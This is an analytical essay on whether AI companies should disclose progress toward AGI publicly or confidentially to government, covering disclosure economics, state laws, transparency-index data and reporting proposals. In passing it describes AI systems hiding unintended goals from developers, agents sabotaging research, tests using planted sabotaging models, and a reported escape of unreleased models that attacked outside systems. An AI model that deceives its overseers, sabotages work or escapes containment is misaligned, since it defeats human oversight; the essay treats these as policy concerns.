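With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below any threshold is half the threshold. If publishing costs 20, the threshold is 40, because a company at 40 ends up with 20 whether it publishes or stays silent. A company at 60 publishes, since that leaves it with 40 instead of 20. A company at 30 stays silent, since publishing would leave it with 10. Investors know this and no longer assume the worst about a silent company, which could be anywhere below 40.

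A higher disclosure cost raises the threshold above which companies publish, so fewer of them do. The threshold is 20 at a cost of 10 and 60 at a cost of 30, and once the cost reaches 50, no company publishes anything. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)* that if the cost falls as information ages, so does the threshold, which could explain why some companies publish late instead of never. Late publication suits a company with a threefold advantage that will last seven months, but forecasters need the figures while they are still current.

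In the model, companies also have a collective reason to resist a norm of openness. In the example with a cost of 20, 60% of companies publish and pay the cost, which lowers the average company's value to 38. If they could all commit to silence, investors would value each of them at 50. Companies with scores near the top would do worse, but a company that didn't yet know its score would choose this arrangement. Smith notes that society's interests may differ, since a proprietary cost to one firm can be a benefit to others.

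A company may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also stops if outsiders think the company may not have the information. Suppose publishing is free, but there is a one-in-five chance that a company has never measured its progress. A company that hasn't measured can't prove it, so one with a poor score can pass for one that hasn't. With the same spread of scores, companies that score below about 31 stay silent. Smith argues that managers usually do have the information, which makes cost the likelier explanation. For AI companies, the likelier explanation probably depends on the measure. They know what they spend on compute, but they may well not know how much AI has sped up their research. If a rule made them measure the speed-up, even without requiring them to publish it, outsiders could infer more from their silence.

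More precise measures of progress would help in a similar way. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's later result that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it then harms them more. Staff surveys and the share of code written by AI are not very precise measures.

Smith points out that the standard models can't account for how often managers publish bad news, which they may do to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. The cost of disclosure is also hard to estimate. Liu-Watts estimates it from companies' earnings forecasts and finds a positive cost for only about a fifth of the companies that issued them, with a median of around 2% of assets among that fifth. It would be unsafe to assume that an AI company's cost is anything like 20 out of 100.

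### Hiding success and hiding failure

In Verrecchia's model, the companies that are furthest ahead always publish. If AI companies behaved this way, outsiders would at least hear about the most advanced systems. But the only audience in the model is investors, who always prefer a higher score. An AI company also has to consider regulators, rivals, customers and the public, and some of them may react badly to rapid progress toward AGI.

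CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers companies that are unsure what their audience wants to hear. A high score could raise a company's share price but also persuade a legislature to restrict the company. A company that can't tell which reaction will be stronger may prefer to say nothing.

Smith describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes some other party more likely to take an action that harms the company. In some of its outcomes, companies disclose only middling results. For example, on the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose publishing is free but a regulator will restrict any company it believes to be above 80, which would cost that company 60. A company at 95 that publishes its score is left with 35. It does better by staying silent, because investors then give it the average value of all the silent companies, about 43. Companies between 43 and 80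 publish, since that raises their value without provoking the regulator. Companies below 43 stay silent because investors might take them for leaders.

About 63% of companies are then silent, and nearly a third of those are above 80. The regulator hears only from companies it has no reason to worry about. This result would break down if the regulator were willing to act on a one-in-three chance, because it would then restrict the silent companies too, and the leaders would have no reason to hide. The result also assumes that investors learn nothing in private. But it shows that silence may be poor evidence that no company is close to AGI.

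A company that has fallen behind has simpler reasons for silence. It needs investors to pay for its next training run, and it needs researchers who could work for a competitor. Both may leave if they think it has lost. It can imply that its best work is unreleased, and outsiders can't test that claim.

There is some evidence of both motives, protecting strengths and hiding weaknesses, at Google DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post that is openly speculative in places, relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

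The post also gives reasons companies might withhold safety research. A company with a better safety technique could advertise itself as the safest supplier, or wait for stricter laws that its rivals would struggle to meet. It might also prefer not to publicise a problem it can't solve, or a solution it considers too expensive to use. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks, but Leo Gao, who works there, said the company publishes most of its research on such risks. According to the post, ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety work.

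It is harder to show that any company has hidden a success for fear of regulation. The private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allowed for a larger speed-up from AI than the public version did, which is suggestive. However, Anthropic cited competition as its reason for redacting METR's later assessment, and a company might also leave out its less certain estimates out of caution. OpenAI and Anthropic have both volunteered striking figures on how much of their research AI now does. This seems to fit Verrecchia's model better than Wagenhofer's, at least while regulators do little in response. Companies would have more reason to hide success if governments began to restrict them on the basis of such figures.

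### The security argument

In 2023, OpenAI gave a safety reason for secrecy that does not depend on profit. Sutskever told Kahn that as models became capable of serious harm, it would be important to limit information about how companies had made them. He went further in the interview with The Verge, excerpted in timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article*. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to give AGI away if it was going to be extraordinarily powerful.

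A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. It has no such control over a published training method. Anyone with enough chips and data, including a foreign government that the company would never accept as a customer, could use the method to build a model without the safeguards. Publication would also give away methods that spies would otherwise have to steal. For a state with its own chips, these could be more useful in the long run than a stolen copy of a model, because the copy will be out of date within months, while the methods would help the state train its next model.

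The threat is greatest from groups that have money and chips but lack expertise. Most criminals could not afford a frontier training run even with perfect instructions, but cheaper methods do bring one within more groups' budgets. In the earlier example, a group with $400m could afford the run only if it knew the method that cut the cost from $1bn to $333m.

Relying on companies to make this judgement has two problems. First, secrecy also serves their commercial interests, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work in a given case. In 2023, Sutskever described competition as the main reason for secrecy and safety as a reason that would matter more later. Second, the premise that AGI is dangerous can also be used against the companies. The blogger at timboucher.ca argues that if AGI is too dangerous for ordinary people to have, this is a strong reason not to leave it in the hands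 of a for-profit company. A company can consistently reply that it should keep its methods from the public, but it is harder to argue from the same premise that a government should not know how far the company has got.

### Methods and summary figures

The main reply to the firms is that their arguments justify withholding methods much better than they justify withholding summary figures. OpenAI said it left both out of the GPT-4 paper. A rival could copy the training method and the way the dataset was built, but knowing the model's size and training compute does not tell anyone how to build GPT-4.

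Arrow's argument depends on copying, so it applies only weakly to figures, but they still have some value to a rival. Suppose a rival could search for the threefold method at a cost of $300m and put its chance of success at one in three. The search would have an expected value of about $222m, so the rival would not try. If a competitor then announced that it had cut its compute by a factor of three, the rival might raise its estimate to 80%. The search would now be worth about $533m, an expected gain of $233m after costs. On these made-up numbers, the figure is worth about a third as much as the method. This figure is unusually revealing because it concerns a single discovery. An annual figure for compute efficiency would combine many improvements, and a rival that already assumed its competitors were improving about as fast as it was would learn little from it.

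Companies can answer that figures reveal more in combination. Anyone can look up GPT-4's benchmark scores. If OpenAI had also published the model's training compute, a rival could have compared both figures with those for its own models and worked out how much more efficient OpenAI was. Companies in other industries also guard figures. Smith cites research by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates. The researchers attribute this to a wish to protect proprietary information.

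But firms can overstate the case for secrecy. According to Mondaq, xAI counts the number of data points it trains on among its trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries of their training data under a Californian law that also covers xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In March 2026, a judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too "generalized, abstract" to be likely to succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*.

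The security argument is also weaker for figures. A foreign laboratory can't train a model with a staff survey or a yearly rate of improvement. Exceptions include detailed permission lists and total compute, from which a hostile government could estimate how much it would need to spend to catch up. But these are reasons to give less detail or to restrict who sees it. Chan and colleagues take the second approach, and suggest confidential reporting to governments on compute distribution, capital share, subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI similarly said in the GPT-4 paper that it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

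Verrecchia's model offers a rough test of a company's explanation for its silence. If publishing a figure costs 2 instead of 20, only companies below 4 should stay silent. GovAI researchers rated staff surveys as costing very little to share, so if most companies still withhold them, the risk of copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The companies may not have run the surveys, or may worry about how people outside the industry would react.

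The company has a real financial reason for that worry. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a theoretical paper in the Journal of Business, defines proprietary information as any information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. By that definition, a figure that leads a regulator to delay a model is as proprietary as a training method. The reason to protect a method is that secrecy lets a company recover what it spent on research it might not otherwise have done. Arrow's argument doesn't justify keeping the pace of automation secret, which mainly prevents other people from acting on accurate information.

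## The case for telling the public

Secrecy prevents almost everyone outside a few companies from acting. Advocates of public disclosure argue that anyone a technology could seriously harm should be able to judge the risk without taking the word of a company that profits from the technology. They also argue that a large number of outside researchers would catch mistakes that a company or government agency would miss.

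The two arguments support disclosing different information. Most people need results in plain language to judge a risk, while researchers need the details behind those results to catch a mistake. The details are more likely than the results to be trade secrets.

### Training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, makes both arguments in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI strictly, as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after achieving it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders will fear that there will be a public backlash, rivals will speed up and the government will shut them down. In the meantime, they could use AGI to automate their research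 and build more powerful systems. He cites the precedent of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid their work on the first atomic bombs from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding.

In this scenario, a few dozen people would check whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo worries most that the system might have goals its developers did not intend and try to stop them from noticing. Developers can find and fix most other faults, but if this system were more capable than they were and had wide access to the company's computers, one such failure could be catastrophic. If the system did exactly what its developers wanted, they would have unprecedented power, which Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse.

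The group would also face choices that expertise can't settle. For example, it might have to decide whether to retrain the system so that people could monitor its reasoning, even though this would be very expensive and make the system less capable. How much risk to accept in exchange for speed is partly a question of values, and the people who bear the risk would have no say in it.

Publishing a company's safety case, the document that explains why it believes a system is safe, might make errors more likely to be caught because more people would read it. Suppose a safety case contains a serious error, and 30 insiders read it, each with a 3% chance of spotting the error. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. If 1,000 outsiders read it instead, each only a tenth as likely to spot the error, the chance is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The calculation assumes that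 readers miss errors independently, which is probably less true of colleagues who share the same training and incentives. But outsiders can't find the error if the company redacts the passage that contains it.

Outsiders have already used a company's disclosure to challenge its reasoning. Redwood Research could dispute Anthropic's estimate of how large a productivity gain would double the pace of AI progress only because Anthropic had published it.

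Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. He also proposes commitments or rules that would make such a promise hard to break. Once a company's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was still using internally. It would also publish an up-to-date safety case, which its employees could criticise in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo would not have companies publish model weights, because he wants to keep them from terrorists.

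He used to think that openness would do more harm than good, because announcing a milestone would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. He says he is not confident in his proposals, and concedes that they would let some bad actors find things out sooner. The spying argument is weaker for rival American companies, which probably know less about one another than a foreign intelligence service does.

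### Voluntary and compulsory disclosure

IFP is more cautious about using the law. Its first recommendation asks companies to publish five kinds of information voluntarily:

- the general science of AI and the capabilities of current systems
- how well AI performs the tasks involved in AI research
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how companies manage the risks of that automation, and what incidents have occurred
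- the documents that set out how a company intends its models to behave

The second recommendation is for Congress to make only part of this compulsory. Companies would have to publish how they manage risk and how they intend their models to behave, report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. IFP thinks bills already before Congress would impose most of these requirements. For example, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require a company to publish how it reviews risks before it uses a model internally.

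The first three kinds of information would be the most useful for tracking AGI, but IFP would leave their disclosure voluntary. It argues that they should still be public, because outside experts could use them to model trends and because the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's commercial concerns. IFP adds that openness used to be normal. In 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data, and in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to the compute and data used to train it. IFP hopes that employees and industry bodies can revive this norm.

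If disclosure is voluntary and only some companies publish, their rivals can learn from them and give nothing back. IFP says that policy should avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, but a norm that only cautious companies follow could have that effect.

### What companies publish when they can choose

The best evidence on voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have produced since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, compute and other resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Two researchers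 independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They resolved disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's researchers, reports that the whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the models' effect on society. On average, companies earned 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 26% for compute, 25% for data on usage, and 29% for impact.

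Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers made several stricter. Fewer companies took part, too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports for six companies themselves, which tends to lower scores because a company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published before.

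The mix of companies also changed, and the four newcomers averaged only 21.5 points. Averages calculated from the individual scores show how much difference this makes.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6 |
| The same nine without Mistral | 55.4 | 53.1 | −2 |
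| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 49.6 | 38.4 | −11 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from the change of companies. Most of the remaining six come from Mistral, a French company whose flagship model had public weights in 2024 but not in 2025. However, large gains at IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, hide a steeper fall among the big American developers. The five developers in the last row, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lost 11 points on average, mostly because of Meta and OpenAI.

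Stricter indicators could explain some of that fall, but they can't explain why some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing its training compute and the size of its dataset. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Transparency declined at several important companies, though the headline figure exaggerates the fall across the industry. The latest edition is from December 2025, so these figures are about a year old.

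The index was not designed to track AGI. It has no indicator for how much research AI does, and it scores models that companies have released. It does cover how a company divides its compute internally, which resembles one of the two measures GovAI's researchers rated most sensitive. IBM, Writer and the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed this breakdown. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for compute.

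The wide range of scores only partly supports Wan and colleagues' view that transparency is mostly a matter of choice. IBM estimated that its flagship model cost about $10m to build, so its methods are probably worth little to a company planning a $1bn training run. The developers whose models are thought to use the most compute also disclosed the least about it. A voluntary disclosure norm would probably work worst at the companies whose progress matters most.

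### What state law adds

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires companies to publish two main documents. The first is a safety framework, which large developers must publish every year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It must describe how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. Catastrophic risks are risks of mass casualties or damage on the order of $1bn. According to LexBlog, companies must publish changes to the framework within 30 days, and large developers may not make false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or whether they follow their framework.

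The second document is a transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes the release date, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part.

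Neither document directly shows how close a company is to AGI. The framework describes procedures, and the company publishes the transparency report only when it releases a model. A late amendment replaced public disclosure of assessments of models in internal use with confidential summaries to the state, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act, which Mondaq says takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use. IFP notes that neither state's law requires disclosure specific to automated research. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside systems. In IFP's view, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

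SB 53 lets companies redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10m to $1m, which is small compared with the value of a method that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in compute.

### Hattingh's two amendments

Hattingh wrote his critique of these redaction rules in September 2025, when the measures in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan were still bills. All four would have let developers make any redactions they considered necessary to protect a trade secret, even if the redactions made a safety framework incomprehensible.

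He sees two risks. A company might honestly redact a real trade secret that the public needs in order to understand a danger, or it might claim a doubtful trade secret to hide something embarrassing.

The bills did include some safeguards. Companies had to describe and justify their redactions as far as they could without revealing the secret, but no rule defined a sufficient justification. Outside California, the bills let the state's attorney general ask for the unredacted document, but did not specify what the attorney general could do with it. The Illinois and Michigan bills also required a yearly audit, though Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the expertise or the interest to contest a questionable claim. The versions that New York and Illinois enacted may differ from the bills described here.

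His first proposed amendment would stop a company from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact the information on other grounds, such as national security, and could still protect secrets that matter less to the public. This limit has precedents. California already excludes some health and safety data from trade secret protection, and Pennsylvania's storage tank rules can require disclosure of a trade secret that bears on public health or the environment.

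His second amendment would let the state contest redactions. The company would send the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them. The attorney general would review the redactions and, before overruling any, let the company respond and suggest another way to inform the public. The company would then publish the corrected document. An independent body could conduct the review instead, and the law could make the review optional or mandatory.

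Hattingh points out that companies in other industries already have to defend their trade secret claims. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge these claims, and the public can petition it to do so. Several states have similar procedures for fracking companies, which often want to keep secret the ingredients of the fluid they inject underground to extract oil and gas.

The comparison with chemical disclosure supports the procedure more than any particular result. An ingredient is fairly definite and an official can look up its hazards, but an attorney general would find it harder to decide how much of an AI testing method the public needs to see. A chemical may stay in use for decades, but if an AI company's training efficiency doubles every few months, a year-long dispute could end after the model in question is obsolete.

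Hattingh gives an example that is useful for judging the amendments. A developer invents an efficient new way to test a model for severe risks, and a competitor could reconstruct it after hearing only the basic premise. Under the bills, the developer could lawfully redact the entire method, so the public would learn that the model had passed a test but not what the test was.

The first amendment would not automatically force the developer to reveal the premise, which could remain a trade secret. If the test looks for models that secretly sabotage research, the developer could publish how many sabotaging models it planted, how many the test caught, and how often it raised a false alarm. If the test caught 95 of 100 planted models, a reader could roughly judge its value without knowing how it worked.

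But suppose the planted models were much easier to catch than a real one would be. Only a critic who knew the premise could see this, and the 95% figure would mislead everyone else. If the developer's case for safety rested mainly on this test, the amendment should require it to publish the premise, which would let rivals copy the test. The developer would lose some of its advantage, but a better safety test would spread across the industry. The public would be harmed later if developers invested less in new safety tests because they expected rivals to copy them.

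A developer would prefer the first interpretation, so the second amendment matters. The attorney general could ask how the developer had made the planted models and challenge the redaction if the answer was poor. The developer could then offer a compromise, such as a fuller description of the planted models. It might also have a legitimate safety reason to withhold the premise, if knowing it would help someone train an unsafe model to pass the test.

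Hattingh considers the first amendment the more important of the two, partly because stronger protection now could make stricter rules harder to defend in court later. For tracking AGI, though, both amendments would help only to a limited extent, because they would reveal more of the documents that the law already requires, and those documents need not contain figures on automated research.

### Filings for investors

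Securities law provides another public channel. Companies with shares listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The annual report includes audited accounts, the main risks to the business, and known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements, so these reports are often more reliable than blog posts.

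Securities disclosure rules, however, are meant to help investors value a company. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but companies have no general duty to disclose even material information. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over omissions that make other statements misleading, but not over pure silence. If an AI agent tried to undermine a company's research but did no financial damage, the company would probably not have to mention it. Nor would it normally have to report what its unreleased models can do or how much of its research is done by AI.

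The accounts are also too broad. Alphabet reports research spending for the whole group, including self-driving cars, so that figure alone doesn't show the capital share of its AI research. Companies also give figures on earnings calls, as Alphabet did for Google's AI-written code, but executives choose most of what they disclose there.

A new accounting rule will help a little. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, will require listed companies to split their main expenses into categories such as employee pay and depreciation. The public will then be able to roughly compare the cost of a company's research staff with the cost of the research equipment it owns, including AI chips. The figures will not separate AI research from other research, and depreciation will not include rented computing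 power.

Companies that have not sold securities to the public generally do not file such accounts. The AI start-ups in the 2025 index, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were all privately held when Wan and colleagues compiled it.

### Boasting and missing context

Critics of publishing such figures can object that companies will choose the ones that make them look good. The index gives this some support. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while results on risk could invite lawsuits. Even the capability scores are hard to check, because only two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so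 a reader can't tell how much of a score comes from training on the answers.

This is mainly an objection to letting companies choose what to publish. A company that had to report the same measures every quarter could not drop one after a bad result. Similarly, under Kokotajlo's proposal, a company that reached a set score on a few benchmarks would have to publish its results on all the others. Companies would still have a reason to train their models for the tests on a fixed list, so someone would have to update the list.

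Another objection is that much of the data means little without context. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents in which AI agents tried to undermine its research, up from 10 the quarter before. If the agents' total working time rose from one million hours to five million, the reported rate fell from 10 to 8 incidents per million hours. Suppose the company's monitoring also improved, catching 80% of incidents instead of 40%. The estimated true rate then fell by 60%, from 25 per million hours to 10, even though the fourfold rise in reported incidents looks alarming.

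The company could solve most of this problem by publishing its incident rate and the share of incidents it catches. If it also published the number of incidents, a rival could work out how many hours its agents had worked, since 40 incidents at 8 per million hours means five million hours. The rival could use that to estimate the company's internal compute, so a company that wanted to keep its compute secret would have to leave out the number of incidents. The share it catches would be an estimate, perhaps from planted incidents, but publishing it would let outsiders question it.

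Readers need context even more when they compare companies. A developer that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than one that barely monitors them, so if disclosure is voluntary, the more careful company may look worse and have a reason to stop disclosing. A reporting rule could avoid this only by requiring every developer to publish both the rate at which it finds incidents and the share it expects to miss.

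## The case for confidential reports to government

A company might leave its number of incidents out of a public report to hide its compute, but it could still give that number to a government office that promised to keep it secret. Advocates of confidential filing would treat most of the sensitive measures this way. Officials would see how far AI had taken over a company's research without revealing it to rivals, and the figures could remain trade secrets.

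Confidential reporting works best for information that would help a rival but that only a few experts need to read, such as the distribution of compute. A regulator could also compare figures from all the leading companies, which no company can do for itself. Confidential reporting works less well for finding errors in a safety case, where more readers help. It also leaves the public relying on officials instead of executives. Kokotajlo objected to secret AGI partly because a small group of executives and officials would make the important decisions, and a confidential filing would mainly help the officials in that group.

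### The ARI blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a detailed plan for such filings, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It proposes a federal law that would set minimum safety standards, have the government examine developers, and require them to report on the automation of their research. ARI singles out automation because it could advance AI faster than officials can revise the standards. ARI also wants officials to see the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls.

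The plan would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100m on training AI models in the past year. Training with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140m on Nvidia H100 chips that cost $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their rated speed, so the two conditions apply to much the same companies. As chips improve, though, a company might do one such run a year for $80m and fall outside the rules.

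The compute threshold will also become outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the lower rate and less than 3 × 10²² at the higher. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. An outdated threshold may not matter much for tracking AGI, since the companies closest to AGI will probably still be among the largest users of compute.

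The spending condition may leave a more serious gap. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress merely by running. ARI counts only spending on training, so a company that spent $90m on training and billions on running AI models to do research would not have to file a report.

ARI bases its timetable on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules for listed companies, which report every quarter on Form 10-Q and disclose certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Covered developers would likewise file every quarter, and within four business days of a material change in how far they had automated their research. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the SEC's system itself, with a dedicated item for AI incidents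 on Form 8-K. Those filings would be public and, like other filings for investors, might reveal little about an unreleased model, whereas ARI's reports would go to officials who want to know about such models.

Each filing would mainly report the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of activity. ARI prefers this measure because an examiner can check it. Companies could supplement it with their own estimates, such as the hours of researcher time the AI had replaced. They would also report what share of the AI's output people had examined, and whether the reviewers had enough time, information and authority to make a difference. Congress would write the four categories into the law and leave the measurement rules to the regulator.

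The public would get summaries for only one category, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI considers it less commercially sensitive than the others and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual report that combined the companies' data.

A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but not for correcting an honest mistake, and never for a truthful disclosure alone. Protecting truthful disclosures would remove only part of the incentive to hide rapid progress, because a truthful filing could still lead to an inspection, heavier reporting duties or a finding that the company had broken its own safety framework. In the earlier example of a regulator that restricts any company with a score above 80, the leader protected itself by staying silent. If filing were compulsory, the leader could avoid the restriction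 only by lying, which is riskier than silence, or by measuring its progress badly, which may be no riskier.

In October, ARI returned to the subject with a proposal that would require major developers to disclose whether they use their own AI to build new models, and how extensively (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, a White House task force was working out the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

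### A change in mid-quarter

Suppose that on 1 April 2027 a developer has 100,000 chips for research, and AI agents working without human steering use 10,000 of them. On 17 May, the company puts a new model in charge of many of its experiments, and the agents' share of research compute rises from 10% to 20%.

With quarterly reports alone, officials would learn of this late and would see only half of the change. The increase comes about halfway through the quarter, so the quarterly average share would be about 15%. ARI leaves the filing deadline to the regulator. If the regulator copied the 40 days that larger listed companies get for a 10-Q, the report would be due on 9 August, 12 weeks after the change. At the estimated doubling rate, software improvements would have raised training efficiency by about half in those 12 weeks.

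The rule on material changes would bring the deadline forward to Friday 21 May. The company would report the new share and any response its safety framework required. It would probably also have to explain how human review had changed. If reviewers had been examining 40% of the agents' output, and the output doubled with the same number of reviewers, they would now be examining 20%.

The regulator could then ask whether that was enough, and could inspect the company's records itself or send an accredited outside body. Stopping the work would be much harder. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could halt development in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A doubling of compute would not meet that test on its own, so the filing would mostly give officials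 time to investigate and prepare.

Rivals would not see the compute figures, but they might see the fall in the review rate, because it belongs to the only category that companies must summarise in public. A rival that knew the number of reviewers had not changed could work out that the agents' output had doubled. A vaguer public summary would prevent this, but everyone else would learn less from it.

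The example depends on details the blueprint leaves open. If the company had doubled its total research compute to 200,000 chips at the same time, the agents' share would still be 10%, and a rule based only on shares would miss the change. If the share had grown by a tenth each week, it would have doubled in a little over seven weeks without a sudden jump. The regulator could catch both cases by asking for totals as well as shares and comparing them with the last quarterly filing instead of the previous week.

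ARI's text starts the four-day period when a company discovers the change, but its table of filings starts it at the change itself. Starting at discovery gives a company a reason not to look. Requiring companies to measure the share every week would mostly solve this problem. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents has a similar weakness, because its four days begin only when the company decides that an incident is material, though it must decide without unreasonable delay.

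Financial regulators have written more precise triggers. Since December 2023, advisers to large hedge funds have had to tell the SEC within 72 hours, in confidence, if a fund loses 20% or more over ten business days. A similar rule for AI might require a company to file a report whenever the compute it uses for autonomous research has risen by half since its last report. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company could not argue about whether it had crossed it.

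### Other channels, past and present

The US government has tried requiring AI developers to file reports once before. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological. Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

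No publicly known model was above the main threshold when Biden signed the order. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order did not specifically require developers to report how much research AI was doing, so it would have been of limited use for tracking automation. Its revocation showed how easily a new president can end a reporting duty that rests on an executive order. ARI wants Congress to pass a law, which would be harder to undo, though ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

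California's SB 53 is the closest American equivalent now in force. Since January 2026, it has required developers with annual revenue above $500m to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

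The summaries cover conclusions about risk, not measures of automation. In the example above, the developer could conclude that doubling its agents' compute had not raised the risk of a catastrophe and send California a summary that omitted the doubling. Even if the conclusion were right, someone using the summary to estimate how fast AI was advancing would not learn the most useful fact.

The European Union's AI Act requires more technical detail. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document how they trained and tested them, including the compute used, and give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and their developers must also notify the Commission and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its requests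 for information with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

The Act's confidentiality rules require officials who receive this material to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, and keep it secure. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market. Its preamble generally excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model used only for research, though the Commission might reply that the research is essential to the next product.

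| Channel | Main threshold | What officials receive | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
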